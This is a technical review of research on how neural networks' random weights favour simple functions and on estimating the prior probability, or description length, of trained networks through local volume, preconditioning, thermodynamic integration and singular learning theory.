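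Dingle and colleagues found that the first condition matters when they multiplied strings of 32 bits by a fixed 32 × 32 matrix of random +1s and −1s, and set each output bit to 1 if the corresponding sum was not negative. Again, more than half of the inputs mapped to fewer than 0.1 per cent of the outputs, but these probable outputs were no simpler than the others. The matrix's 1,024 random bits determine which outputs come up often. Dingle and colleagues then built matrices from a single row, shifted by one place each time, and found a bias towards simple outputs only when that row had a very simple pattern. According to *Multiclass classification utilising an estimated algorithmic probability prior* (2022), researchers still do not fully understand which systems show the bias.

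Real data cause a similar problem. If each function is a labelling of 1,000 photographs, the photographs are part of the map, and they take far more bits to describe than the 1,000 labels. The inequality for K(f | map) still holds, so a probable labelling has a short description given the photographs, though the list of labels may look random without them.

### Simple functions that random weights rarely produce

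Although a function with high probability must be simple, some simple functions have low probability. One example is the function that copies a string of bits from input to output, which a very short program can compute however long the string is. A fully connected network, in which every unit of one layer feeds every unit of the next, needs a suitable arrangement of weights for each bit separately, so random weights are unlikely to produce this function. Chris Mingard, who led several of the studies discussed here, attributes the example to his co-author Joar Skalse in the comments on *Parsing Chris Mingard on Neural Networks*, an online summary of this research. He adds that the low probability would explain why networks have trouble learning to copy, provided that training finds functions roughly in proportion to their prior probability.

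*Generic predictions of output probability based on complexities of inputs and outputs* shows that random sampling rarely produces such exceptions. To apply the argument to a network, suppose there are N equally probable weight settings, and that −log₂ P(f) exceeds K(f) by d bits. Then N × P(f) of the settings produce f. We can specify any one of them by describing f, which takes K(f) bits, and giving the setting's position among those that produce f, which takes log₂ N + log₂ P(f) bits. The total is log₂ N − d bits, which is d fewer than a typical setting needs. There are only about 2^(log₂ N − d) descriptions that short, so at most about one setting in 2^d can have one. If the map from weights to functions is simple, random weights will therefore give a function 20 or more bits below the bound at most about once in a million draws.

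A great many functions may still lie far below the bound. Dingle and colleagues expect this, and note that a function picked uniformly at random from all functions is unlikely to lie close to the bound. The guarantee holds only when the weights are drawn at random. If training leads to a function d bits below the bound, −log₂ P overstates that function's complexity by d bits. A low value of −log₂ P is therefore good evidence that a network is simple, but a high value is only weak evidence that it is complex.

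### Is the bound trivial?

Critics in online debates have correctly objected that the bound is nearly trivial, because it would also hold for a network that could compute only constant or linear functions. If a map has N equally probable outputs, the bound requires each output to have a description of about log₂ N bits, which is true of the items on any list of length N. The single neuron also satisfies the bound, although it cannot compute XOR.

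Solomonoff's method of prediction, which uses algorithmic probability as its prior, can learn any computable pattern from enough data because every function with a short program has a substantial prior probability. A commenter on *Parsing Chris Mingard on Neural Networks* points out that this ability depends on simple functions being probable, whereas the papers prove only that probable functions are simple. Mingard agreed and replied that he and his co-authors had not claimed the converse. The bound therefore gives no reason to think that a network can learn every simple pattern.

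It also doesn't show that random networks have any bias. Valle Pérez and colleagues acknowledge that it only describes the form a bias would take. In 2019, Mingard and colleagues showed that one very simple network does have a bias. They proved that a neuron with inputs of 0 and 1 and no constant term b is equally likely to give each possible number T of outputs equal to 1. The proof fixes the sizes of the n weights and lets their signs vary. All 2ⁿ combinations of signs are equally probable, and each gives a different T. With two weights, the first larger in size, the signs ++, +−, −+ and −− give T = 3, 2, 1 and 0.

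Each value of T has the same probability, but very few functions have an extreme T. With seven inputs, the neuron can compute one function with T = 0, which has probability 1/128, or 7 bits. It can compute seven with T = 1, which have an average probability of 1/896, or 9.8 bits. For each T near 64, the same 1/128 is divided among far more functions. Functions with extreme T are also simple, in that each has a logical formula with fewer than 2n × min(T, 2ⁿ − T) operations. This establishes a bias towards simplicity without any algorithmic information theory, but the simplicity is modest, since these functions give nearly the same answer to every input. One of the paper's authors calls this bias "fairly trivial" in the same online discussion, and adds that the theorem does not explain why 010101… comes up more often than other functions with equal numbers of zeros and ones.

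### Changing how the inputs are written

The additive constant in Kolmogorov complexity has a counterpart in networks, but a less harmless one. Take the neuron with two inputs and its Gaussian prior again, and write the inputs as 0 and 1 instead of −1 and +1. An input s of ±1 corresponds to x = (s + 1)/2, so

w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + b = 2w₁x₁ + 2w₂x₂ + (b − w₁ − w₂).

The neuron can compute the same 14 functions with either kind of input by using different weights, but the functions' probabilities depend on the kind of input.

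The constant function "true" now requires b, w₁ + b, w₂ + b and w₁ + w₂ + b all to be positive. These four conditions define a cone whose neighbouring faces meet at 135°, 135°, 144.74° and 144.74°. The cone cuts the unit sphere in a four-sided figure whose area is the sum of these angles minus 360°, which is 199.47°, or 3.481 radians. Dividing by 4π gives a probability of 0.277, compared with 0.108 for inputs of ±1. The same method gives the other probabilities.

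| Function | How many | Probability, ±1 | Bits, ±1 | Probability, 0/1 | Bits, 0/1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 2 | 0.108 | 3.21 | 0.277 | 1.85 |
| One variable or its negation | 4 | 0.108 | 3.21 | 0.048 | 4.38 |
| OR and its negation | 2 | 0.044 | 4.51 | 0.042 | 4.58 |
| One variable true and the other false, and negations | 4 | 0.044 | 4.51 | 0.035 | 4.82 |
| AND and its negation | 2 | 0.044 | 4.51 | 0.015 | 6.10 |
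| XOR and its negation | 2 | 0 | infinite | 0 | infinite |

With inputs of 0 and 1, OR is simpler than AND, although swapping "true" and "false" everywhere turns one into the other. Complexity also depends on the shape of the prior. A commenter on *Parsing Chris Mingard on Neural Networks* calculated some of these volumes for weights drawn uniformly from a cube: 13/48 for the constant function, 2/48 for OR and 1/48 for AND. Under this prior, AND has a complexity of 5.58 bits instead of 6.10.

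Changing how the inputs are encoded can change the neuron's description length by an amount that grows without limit as the number of inputs n grows, whereas it changes Kolmogorov complexity by at most the length of a short conversion program, whatever the function. With inputs of ±1, the constant function "true" requires b to exceed |w₁| + … + |wₙ|. The density of each |wᵢ| is at most √(2/π), so for a given positive b, the sum is below b with probability at most (2/π)^(n/2) bⁿ/n!. Averaging over b gives a probability below 2^(−297) for n = 100. With inputs of 0 and 1, it is enough for b and all 100 weights to be positive, which has probability 2^(−101). The same function therefore takes more than 297 bits in one encoding and at most 101 in the other. Programmers usually reduce the variance of the weights as n grows, which narrows this gap but does not remove it.

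### Lempel-Ziv complexity as a stand-in for K

To test the bound, researchers need a K̃ they can compute. For truth tables they mostly use a measure based on the compression method that Lempel and Ziv published in 1976. The method reads a string from left to right and cuts it into words, each the shortest piece that has not occurred before. The string 0101… splits into 0, then 1, then the rest, which only repeats what came earlier. Dingle and colleagues count the words, average the counts for the string and its reverse, and multiply by log₂ of the string's length. For a truth table of 128 entries the multiplier is 7, so 0101… has a Lempel-Ziv complexity of 3 × 7 = 21. A special rule gives strings of all zeros or all ones a complexity of 7.

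This measure is a weak substitute for K. It depends on the order in which the truth table lists the input strings, which is not a property of the function. For example, a random network is equally likely to produce each of the seven functions that copy one of seven input bits, because the prior is the same for every bit. But if the table lists the strings in numerical order, copying the first or last bit has a complexity of 21, while copying any of the other five has a complexity of 28.

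Lempel-Ziv complexity also detects only repetition. The digits of π have a short program, yet they look as complex as random digits. Valle Pérez and colleagues found a milder version of this problem in some functions they obtained from random networks. These functions had the highest possible Lempel-Ziv complexity, but trained networks still learned them better than a learner that picks uniformly at random among all the functions that fit the training data. On truly random functions, the networks did no better than that learner. The researchers take this as a sign that networks are biased towards a kind of simplicity that Lempel-Ziv complexity only partly captures.

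This kind of simplicity may not be the kind that K measures. Mingard and colleagues cite several studies that use smoothness instead, meaning that small changes to the input rarely change the output. Smooth functions tend to have short descriptions, but many functions with short descriptions are not smooth. A commenter on *Parsing Chris Mingard on Neural Networks* objected to any mention of Kolmogorov complexity because the measures in these experiments cover only some of the ways to compress a function. Mingard conceded that K is not the best measure here and said it comes up only because of the bound, which seems to fit several different measures quite well.

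### Sampling small networks

The main evidence that random networks are biased towards simple functions comes from drawing their weights at random and counting how often each function appears. Valle Pérez and colleagues used a network with seven inputs and two hidden layers of 40 ReLUs, units that output zero if their sum is negative and the sum itself otherwise. There are 2¹²⁸, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸, possible truth tables, and the network can compute almost all of them. If they were equally probable, 100 million draws would almost certainly give 100 million different functions. In the experiment, some functions came up many times, and all the frequent ones had low Lempel-Ziv complexity. The plots leave out functions that came up only once, because their true probabilities may be far below one in 100 million. Even a function that came up twice was about 10³¹ times more frequent than it would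 be if all were equally probable.

In a larger sample of 10¹⁰ draws, the r-th most common function had a probability close to 1/(88.7 r), where 88.7 is the natural logarithm of 2¹²⁸. By this formula, the most common function has a probability of 0.011, or 6.5 bits. If the formula held for every function, the probabilities would span 39 orders of magnitude. The sample covers only about the first ten of these, and the rest are extrapolated.

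The result depended little on the distribution of the weights or the measure of complexity. The frequent functions also had short logical formulas, and changing one input seldom changed their output. In a convolutional network, a type designed for images, the probability of a labelling of 1,000 CIFAR-10 images was closely related to the critical sample ratio, which is the share of inputs that have a close neighbour with a different answer. The number of layers mattered more. Going from a single neuron to two hidden layers made complex functions more common, probably because the larger network can compute more of them. With five or eight hidden layers, the distribution moved back towards simple functions.

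Mingard and colleagues ran similar experiments in 2019 with 100 million draws, and looked separately at functions with T = 64, which their theorem does not distinguish from one another. Simple ones such as 0101… still came up more often than the rest, although this preference was weaker with uniformly distributed weights than with Gaussian ones. They also proved that, in very wide networks, each additional ReLU layer strengthens the bias towards giving the same answer to most inputs.

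### Ordered and chaotic networks

A bias towards simple functions does not by itself make them common, because complex functions are far more numerous. Roughly 2^K functions have complexity K. If each has a probability proportional to 2^(−αK), the chance that a random network computes some function of complexity K is proportional to 2^((1−α)K). If α is 1, the bias offsets the greater number of complex functions, and all levels of complexity are about equally likely. If α is 0.9, a complexity of 120 is about 1,000 times as likely as a complexity of 20.

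In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) varied the strength of the bias by replacing the ReLUs with tanh units, whose output levels off at −1 and +1, and changing σ_w, the standard deviation of the random weights. When σ_w is small, the network is in an ordered regime, where similar inputs stay similar from layer to layer. When σ_w is large, the network is in a chaotic regime, where small differences between inputs grow with each layer until the outputs are nearly unrelated. The choice of σ_w hardly matters in ReLU networks. If we ignore the constants added to each unit's sum, multiplying all the weights by the same positive number only rescales the output, which leaves a yes-or-no answer unchanged.

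Mingard and colleagues drew 100 million weight settings for networks with seven inputs and ten layers of 40 units. At σ_w = 1, all levels of Lempel-Ziv complexity were about equally likely. At σ_w = 8, nearly every draw gave a complex function, but there was still a strong bias towards simple ones. They estimate that the simplest functions were each about 10²⁵ times as probable as the average function, though this is still a probability of only about 3 × 10⁻¹⁴, or 45 bits.

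The bound could not have predicted this difference, because its estimate of the slope depends only on the number of possible functions and the highest complexity among them, which are the same for every σ_w. Both results are consistent with this upper bound, but it is far from tight for simple functions at σ_w = 8. This fits a 2019 warning by Mingard and colleagues that the bound depends mainly on the function and only weakly on the network, so it may miss the effects of architecture.

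The weaker bias made the networks worse at learning simple functions. Mingard and colleagues trained each network to fit 64 of the 128 inputs without error, starting from 1,000 different random weight settings, and tested it on the other 64. On simple target functions, the networks with σ_w = 8 made many more mistakes than those with σ_w = 1, and they typically learned functions more complex than the target. Both did badly on very complex targets. A learner that picked uniformly at random from the 2⁶⁴ functions that fit the training data did no better than chance on any target.

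In another test they discarded every solution above a chosen level of complexity. Error was lowest when this limit equalled the target's complexity. Raising the limit further made the unbiased learner steadily worse but had little effect on the network with σ_w = 1, which rarely arrived at complex functions anyway.

Image classifiers showed the same tendency. Mingard and colleagues trained tanh networks with layers of 200 units on 1,000 MNIST images or 5,000 CIFAR-10 images. Test error rose with σ_w and the number of layers, and random networks with a larger σ_w gave labellings with a higher critical sample ratio. Replacing a quarter or half of the MNIST training labels with wrong ones, which makes the target more complex, reduced the advantage of the more strongly biased network.

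These experiments are stronger evidence than the earlier ones because they change the bias and measure the effect. They do not fully isolate the effect of the bias, since σ_w also affects where training starts and how it proceeds. Mingard and colleagues addressed this by predicting the complexity of the trained networks from the prior and the training data alone, and the predictions matched the main trends for both values of σ_w. Researchers disagree about how closely training follows the prior in general.

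*Neural Redshift* (2024) also links the typical complexity of random networks to the scale of the weights and the activation function (the rule, such as ReLU or tanh, that turns a unit's summed input into its output), but EleutherAI's attempt to replicate the work failed. If the link is real, the bias towards simple functions comes from common design choices rather than from neural networks as such. The tanh results also support this explanation.

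Most of this evidence comes from small networks with fully connected layers. In 2022, Bhattamishra and colleagues studied simplicity bias in transformers, the architecture behind most language models, and Mingard and colleagues cite their work as further evidence for such a bias. However, Mingard and colleagues think much of the recent progress in large models such as GPT-4 probably comes from biases that the training algorithm adds. A measurement on random weights cannot detect those biases.

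## Estimating the probability of a trained network

Counting how often a behaviour turns up under random weights works only for common behaviours. A sample of 10¹⁰ draws can measure description lengths up to about 33 bits, and even a small trained network has a far greater length. For these networks, researchers start from the trained weights, move them in random directions, and record how far they can go before the behaviour changes too much. They use these distances to estimate the size of the region of weights that roughly preserves the behaviour.

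*Understanding Generalization through Visualizations* (Huang, Emam et al., 2019) used this method to compare networks that generalise well with networks that generalise badly. It defined the region as the points near the anchor where the loss is below 0.1, without specifying what counts as near. Scherlis and Belrose showed that the method measures a star domain, the set of points reachable from the anchor in a straight line without leaving the region. The local volume is the prior probability of this set. Scherlis and Belrose also replaced the loss with the KL divergence from the anchor and ordinary volume with prior probability, and they improved the choice of directions.

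### Measuring a region from the inside

In two dimensions, one can cut a star domain into thin slices that meet at the anchor, like a pizza. A slice with a small angle dφ and radius r has area ½r²dφ, so the area of the whole domain is π times the average of r² over all directions. With n weights, the slices are narrow cones whose volume is proportional to rⁿ, and the formula becomes

V = ωₙ × E[r(u)ⁿ],

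where ωₙ is the volume of a ball of radius 1 in n dimensions, u is a random direction and r(u) is the distance from the anchor to the edge of the region in that direction. The algorithm estimates the average from a limited number of directions:

1. Draw a random direction u, with all directions equally likely.
2. Guess a distance r, move the weights from the anchor θ to θ + ru, and run the network on a fixed set of test inputs. If the average KL divergence from the anchor's outputs is below the threshold, the edge is further away. If not, it is closer. Halve the interval and repeat until r is accurate enough.
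3. Turn r into an estimate of the volume, using rⁿ or the Gaussian version described below.
4. Repeat for k directions and average the results.

The binary search in step 2 requires running the network but not computing gradients. Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, used 500 directions per network, which took 50,000 passes over the dataset. If the behaviour changes too much and then recovers further along the line, the search may find the later edge and overestimate the radius.

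Scherlis and Belrose applied the algorithm to three networks: a handwritten-digit classifier with 4,810 weights, a ConvNeXt image classifier with 3.4 million weights, and Pythia 31M. The test inputs were 773 digits, 1,024 CIFAR-10 images, and 20 passages of text totalling 10,926 tokens (words or parts of words).

Infinite radii are a problem for the formula with rⁿ. They occur even in the two-input neuron, where the region for AND is an infinite cone. From any anchor inside the cone, 4.4 per cent of all directions never reach an edge. Scherlis and Belrose therefore weight each point on the line by the prior density ρ:

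P = nωₙ × E[ ∫₀^{r(u)} ρ(θ + ru) rⁿ⁻¹ dr ].

The factor rⁿ⁻¹ grows with distance because the cone widens, but the Gaussian density eventually falls faster. For an anchor at the origin and a prior with standard deviation σ, their product peaks at r = σ√(n − 1), which is about 5,600σ for 31 million weights. Distances far beyond the peak add almost nothing to the integral, so it is finite even when the radius is infinite. The integrand rises and falls too steeply for simple numerical methods, so Scherlis and Belrose approximate its logarithm by a parabola near the peak. The error from this approximation is smaller than the computer's rounding error.

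The Gaussian is centred at zero, as it is at initialisation. EleutherAI notes that researchers who estimate learning coefficients centre it at the anchor instead. That would remove from the description length the bits needed to describe how far training has moved the weights, but the result would no longer be the probability of drawing the network at random.

### Why the average is almost always too small

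The estimate is unbiased, so its average over all possible sets of random directions equals the true volume. But nearly every set gives far too small a volume, because rⁿ varies enormously between directions and most of the volume lies in directions that random sampling almost never finds.

Consider an ellipsoid with its centre at the anchor, where half of the n axes have length 1 and the other half have length 10. (Length here means the distance from the centre to the surface.) The distance to the surface in direction u satisfies

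1/r² = Σ uᵢ²/Rᵢ²,

where Rᵢ is the length of axis i. A random direction in many dimensions has nearly half of its squared length along the short axes and half along the long ones. So 1/r² is close to ½ × 1 + ½ × 0.01 = 0.505, and r is close to 1.407. But the true volume is ωₙ times the product of all the axis lengths, so the ellipsoid has the same volume as a ball whose radius is their geometric mean, √(1 × 10) = 3.162. The typical estimate is too low by a factor of 3.162/1.407 = 2.25 per dimension. At a million dimensions, the factor is 2.25 to the power of a million, or about 350,000 orders of magnitude.

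| Number of weights | True volume divided by median estimate from one direction |
|---|---|
| 2 | 5.05 |
| 20 | 1.1 × 10⁷ |
| 1,000 | about 10³⁵² |
| 1,000,000 | about 10^(352,000) |

The typical r² is the harmonic mean of the squared axis lengths, while the volume depends on their geometric mean. The harmonic mean is never larger than the geometric mean, and the two are equal only for a ball. A few short axes greatly reduce the harmonic mean, because a step in a random direction moves along all the axes at once and reaches the edge once it goes too far along the short ones.

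The average is still correct because of extremely rare directions. Most of the ellipsoid's volume lies in directions that have about 99 per cent of their squared length along the long axes. The radius there is about 7.1, so in a million dimensions each such direction contributes 10^(703,000) times as much as a typical one. Multiplying this by the chance of drawing one, about 10^(−352,000), gives the missing factor of about 10^(352,000). A reasonable estimate would need something like 10^(352,000) draws.

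With a feasible number of draws, the largest radius determines the estimate. In a network with n = 1,000,000 weights, a radius of 1.001 contributes 10⁴³⁴ times as much as a radius of 1.000. Scherlis and Belrose found that the average was already very close to the largest sample for their network of 4,810 weights. Fan and colleagues therefore approximate log V as n log r_max, where r_max is the longest radius found. This omits the division by the number of directions, k, which makes no visible difference on this scale. Their volume estimates rise almost every time they add directions, and they interpret only the differences between networks.

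The volumes are too large or small for a computer to store directly, so Scherlis and Belrose work with logarithms. By Jensen's inequality, the logarithm of an unbiased estimate is too low on average. For example, an estimate that is equally likely to be 1 or 100 averages 50.5, but its base-10 logarithm averages 1, which corresponds to a value of 10. If the natural logarithm of the estimate has a normal distribution with standard deviation s, its average is s²/2 below the logarithm of the true value.

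The spread of the samples does not show how large the error is. Scherlis and Belrose derive the variance of the logarithm for an ellipsoid, but the published result has one factor of n too many. With that corrected, the standard deviation for the million-dimensional example is about 300 orders of magnitude. The largest of 1,000 samples would typically lie about 1,000 orders of magnitude above the middle one, which would still leave the estimate 351,000 orders of magnitude too low. Correcting the estimate with s²/2 would add only about 104,000 orders of magnitude, because the true distribution has a heavier tail than the normal approximation.

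### A confident lower bound

The estimate can be far too low, but it is very unlikely to be much too high. Markov's inequality states that a quantity that is never negative exceeds c times its average with probability at most 1/c. If it did so more often, those cases alone would push the average above its own value. The estimated volume is never negative, and its average is the true local volume V, so

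probability that the estimate is at least 10ᵐ × V ≤ 10⁻ᵐ.

An overestimate of 100 orders of magnitude has a probability of at most 10⁻¹⁰⁰, and it would be negligible on a scale of millions of orders of magnitude. In practice, the estimate is therefore a lower bound on the local volume, and its negative logarithm is an upper bound on the description length. Both bounds assume that the binary search finds the correct radii.

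The bound can also be used to compare versions of the algorithm, since the one with the largest result is the most accurate. It does not justify comparing networks this way, because their estimates could be too low by different amounts. Suppose network A's estimated volume is 1,000 orders of magnitude above network B's. If B's region has more uneven axes, its estimate could be too low by a much larger factor, and its true volume could be larger than A's. Fan and colleagues mention a related risk, that a small region might look large because one random direction happens to follow a rare flat axis. They argue that the differences they measured are larger than these errors, and they found the same trends with only 50 directions.

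### Preconditioning

Drawing long directions more often would reduce the error. Scherlis and Belrose do this by multiplying each random direction u by a matrix P, called a preconditioner, to get a vector v = Pu. They measure the radius r in the direction of v and replace rⁿ with (r/|v|)ⁿ, where |v| is the length of v. Dividing by |v|ⁿ corrects for drawing some directions more often than others.

This amounts to measuring the region in new coordinates that stretch some axes and shrink others. P must have determinant 1 so that the change of coordinates preserves volume. For the ellipsoid, the best P divides the coordinates along the long axes by √10 and multiplies those along the short axes by √10. This turns the ellipsoid into a ball of radius 3.162, so measuring the radius along any single direction gives the exact volume.

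The axes of a real region are unknown, but we can guess them from the curvature of the KL divergence at the anchor. The Hessian H is the matrix of the divergence's second derivatives. If the divergence were exactly quadratic, the region would be an ellipsoid, and a P proportional to H^(−1/2) would make it a ball. H has n² entries, or about 10¹⁵ for Pythia 31M, so using the full matrix is feasible only for very small networks. An alternative is to use only the diagonal of H, which has one entry per weight and stretches each weight's axis separately. Computing the diagonal exactly takes as much computation as the whole matrix, but the HesScale method approximates it well.

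For large networks, Scherlis and Belrose use numbers already computed during training by Adam, a popular variant of SGD. Adam keeps running averages of each weight's gradient (the first moment) and squared gradient (the second moment). A weight with a small second moment has had little effect on the loss, so its axis is probably long.

In tests on the digit classifier with 3,000 directions, preconditioning with the diagonal, HesScale or Adam's second moments gave very similar volumes, all much larger than with no preconditioning. Adam's first moments gave a smaller improvement. The full Hessian, which would be perfect for an ellipsoid, gave almost the same result as no preconditioning.

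This surprised Scherlis and Belrose. They suggest that the directions flattest right at the anchor may differ slightly from those in which the region extends furthest. Such errors have a large effect because the volume depends on the radius to the power of n. But they could not explain why stretching only the axes of individual weights works so much better. The result at least shows that the region is not close to the ellipsoid the Hessian describes, so the exact formulas for ellipsoids are only a rough guide to real networks.

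Preconditioning with Adam's second moments also raised the estimates for ConvNeXt and Pythia 31M, and reduced the spread of the samples. The preconditioned estimates were several standard deviations above most of the plain samples, too far to match by drawing more directions. One plain sample for ConvNeXt was an exception. Its direction gave nearly as large a volume as the preconditioned ones and determined the average of the plain samples. This is an example in a real network of the rare long directions in the ellipsoid calculation.

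The error that remains after preconditioning cannot be determined from any preconditioner. The plain method's error is at least the difference between the plain and preconditioned estimates, which was millions of orders of magnitude in some cases. Scherlis and Belrose write that they do not know how close their best estimates are to the truth. They always give the plain estimate as well, because a preconditioner could suit one network better than another.

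### One in 10^(3.6×10⁸)

Random weights have an estimated chance of about 1 in 10^(3.6×10⁸) of producing a network whose average KL divergence from Pythia 31M is at most 0.01 nats. Scherlis and Belrose compare this to correctly guessing one particular atom in the observable universe 4.5 million times in a row.

The result is 1.2 billion bits, or 39 bits per weight, which is more than the 32 bits per weight of an ordinary file that reproduces the network exactly. It is this high because the volume is underestimated and because training has moved the weights far from the prior.

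A rough formula shows how both can add bits. Suppose that all weights have the same prior standard deviation σ. Let z be the root-mean-square size of the trained weights in units of σ, and let δ be the amount of random noise per weight, also in units of σ, that takes the network to the edge of the region. Without preconditioning, and for small δ, the estimate is then about

log₂(1/δ) + 0.72 × (z² − 1) bits per weight.

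The first term measures the precision needed, and the second measures the bits added by weights that are unusually large under the prior. If training had not changed the typical size of the weights, z would be 1, and 39 bits per weight would require a δ of about 2 × 10⁻¹². This is implausible, because storing a weight in 32 bits can change it by about 3 parts in 10⁸ with no noticeable effect. If the network tolerates noise of one thousandth of σ, precision accounts for 10 bits, and the rest requires weights about 6.4 times their typical size under the prior. Large weights therefore probably account for much of the estimate.

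Large weights do not necessarily account for much of the true description length. If a weight has no effect on the outputs, the region extends along its axis to values that are common under the prior, so the weight adds nothing to the true length, however far training has moved it. The estimator does not detect this because a random direction changes all the weights together, and it reaches the edge of the region once the sensitive weights have moved too far, when the others have barely moved. The estimator therefore adds length for large weights that have no effect.

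Many of Pythia 31M's weights cannot affect the measured behaviour. Its vocabulary contains about 50,000 tokens, and each has 256 weights that the network uses only when it reads that token. The test passages contain at most 10,926 different tokens, so at least 39,000 are missing. The weights for these missing tokens, at least 10 million of the network's 31 million, should therefore add nothing to the description length. Adam's second moments can correct only part of this error, because the missing tokens occur in the training data and so their weights have nonzero gradients. A longer test text would use more of these weights, which would make the true region smaller.

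### What a local measure leaves out

Even a perfect measurement of the local volume would miss other parts of weight space where networks behave in the same way. The quantities are in a fixed order:

total probability of the behaviour ≥ local volume ≥ estimate,

where the second inequality holds with near certainty. The total is the quantity that would determine how often random draws produce the behaviour.

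Including the copies that come from reordering hidden units in a layer of width 1,024 multiplies the local volume by at most 1,024!, which shortens the description by at most log₂(1,024!), or about 8,770 bits. Pythia 31M has six layers of this width, so the total correction is at most about 53,000 bits, or 0.004 per cent of the estimate. This is negligible, unlike the correction for the small MNIST classifier discussed earlier.

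Other points belong to the same connected region, but the straight line to them from the anchor leaves the region. Rescaling a unit's weights can produce such points. For example, if two weights a and b affect the output only through their product, the settings (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) are equivalent. Their midpoint is (5.5, 0.55), where the product is about 3, so the output is about three times too large. The equivalent settings form a curve, and the star domain includes only a short piece of it. Fan and colleagues give a similar example in which the star domain has the same volume whichever equivalent network is the anchor, but this is not true in general.

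The number of separate regions with the same behaviour but a different internal solution is unknown. Reducing the description length of Pythia 31M by even 1 per cent, or 12 million bits, would take about 2^(12,000,000) regions of the same size as the one measured. That many could exist in a space with 31 million dimensions, and measurements around one anchor cannot rule it out. Fan and colleagues use the same possibility to explain why training sometimes reached a region smaller than others they had found, since many small regions can have a larger total volume than a few big ones.

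Networks in different parts of a low-loss region can perform very differently on test data, so Fan and colleagues suggest that the local volume around one network may be more informative than the region's total volume. This argument is weaker for a region defined by KL divergence, where all the networks behave alike on the test inputs. Scherlis and Belrose expect such regions to be more compact than low-loss regions and closer to a star domain, so a local measurement should miss less of their volume.

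### Slower estimators

Scherlis and Belrose propose thermodynamic integration as a more accurate method that could serve as a check on theirs. It came from physics, and according to *Extrapolation of Tempered Posteriors* (2025), comparisons have found it among the most promising ways to estimate a marginal likelihood. It moves gradually from the prior to a tiny region, rather than in one step, and adds up the changes in log probability along the way.

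To use it for a behavioural region, replace the sharp edge with a function L(θ′) that is 1 at the anchor and falls towards zero as the behaviour changes. Let Z be the average of L over the prior, which is a probability with a soft edge. For each β between 0 and 1, consider the distribution proportional to ρ(θ′)L(θ′)^β. At β = 0 this is the prior, and at β = 1 it is concentrated on the region. *Adaptive Model-Switch Thermodynamic Integration* (2026) gives the resulting formula,

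ln Z = ∫₀¹ E_β[ln L] dβ,

where E_β is the average over the distribution for β. In practice, one collects samples at a series of values of β, averages ln L at each and adds up the area under the curve.

This avoids the main problem with random directions, because it averages logarithms rather than enormous powers. For an ellipsoid with a soft edge and a Gaussian prior around its centre, the integral gives

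−ln Z = Σ ½ ln(1 + σ²/Rᵢ²).

Each axis adds a term, which is close to ln(σ/Rᵢ) if the axis is much shorter than σ. The sum therefore depends on the geometric mean of the axis lengths, as the true volume does.

Getting the samples is difficult. Scherlis and Belrose suggest stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which adds random noise to each step of SGD so that the weights keep moving instead of settling at a minimum. At every β, SGLD has to run until its samples represent the whole distribution, which can take unrealistically long for deep networks. The values of β also have to be close together near zero. If an axis is 1,000 times shorter than σ, half of its contribution comes from values of β below 0.001. When β is this small, the weights can move far from the anchor and into other regions, so the method may measure more than the local volume. Scherlis and Belrose left this method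 for future work, along with an option that requires less compute, using SGLD only to find candidate directions.

The Wang–Landau algorithm, also from physics, measures all of weight space without an anchor. *Correlation between entropy and generalizability in a neural network* (2022) used it to calculate the logarithm of the volume at each combination of training loss and test accuracy. In *Density of states in neural networks*, Mele, Menichetti and colleagues (2024) applied it across all values of the loss in networks with binary weights, where the volume is the number of weight settings.

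Pakman and colleagues describe the algorithm for networks whose weights are all +1 or −1. Let g(A, Q) be the number of weight settings with training accuracy A and test accuracy Q. The algorithm starts with the same estimate of g for every pair of accuracies. It then repeatedly flips a few weights at random and accepts the change with probability min(1, g(A, Q)/g(A′, Q′)), where A′ and Q′ are the new accuracies. After each step it multiplies the estimate of g at the current accuracies by a factor f > 1. This makes a return to the same accuracies less likely, so the search moves on to rarer ones. Once it has visited all pairs of accuracies about equally often, it reduces f to √f and continues. The estimates settle as f approaches 1.

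Pakman and colleagues ran this on their image classifiers, which had up to about 152,000 weights. They used several searches that covered overlapping ranges of accuracy and occasionally exchanged weight settings. With 300 or 600 training images, each run took between 274 and 645 hours on four or six graphics processors. To reduce the running time, they considered only settings with at most five errors on the training set and a limited range of test accuracies. Their results therefore give the relative sizes of regions but not their absolute probabilities. A search over all accuracies would give both, because the counts would have to add up to 2ᴺ, the number of possible settings of N weights.

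Later researchers have also developed local measures that do not estimate a total probability. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* returned to measuring regions of low training loss, and scaled its random directions to the size of the weights in each part of the network. *Dataset Complexity Shapes Finite-Distance Loss Geometry in Neural Networks* (2026) uses local entropy, which measures how much of weight space at a fixed distance from the trained network still has a low loss. Every direction counts, and those with lower losses count more, so the method does not need to locate a sharp boundary. But each result applies to only one distance and is not a description length for the network.

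## How fast the region shrinks as the tolerance tightens

The figure of 1.2 billion bits for Pythia 31M is for a tolerance of 0.01 nats of KL divergence. A stricter tolerance gives a smaller region and a longer description. Singular learning theory, which Watanabe developed from 2001 onwards, measures complexity by how fast the region shrinks as the tolerance goes to zero. The local volume, by contrast, is the region's size at one tolerance.

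### Watanabe's law

Let d be the number of weights and L(w) the average loss of a network with weights w over all the data that its source could produce, not only the training set. Take a minimum w* of L and a ball around it that contains no lower point. V(ε) is the volume of the weights in this ball whose loss is less than ε above L(w*). As ε goes to zero,

V(ε) ~ c ε^λ (−log ε)^(m−1).

Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, call λ the local learning coefficient of w*. It is always a rational number. The multiplicity m is a positive whole number, usually 1 in simple cases, and c is a positive constant. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) weights the volume by the prior, which makes V(ε) a probability. If the prior density is smooth and positive around w*, it affects c but not λ or m. For m = 1 the description length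 is

−log₂ V(ε) ≈ λ log₂(1/ε) − log₂ c,

so each halving of the tolerance adds λ bits.

In a regular model, different weights always give different predictions, and the loss curves upwards in every direction from the minimum. For small ε the region is then an ellipsoid with d axes, each of length proportional to √ε, so its volume is proportional to ε^(d/2), and λ = d/2 whatever the data. Neural networks are singular, meaning they break at least one of these conditions. One can often change their weights without changing the function, so λ is usually below d/2 and depends on the data.

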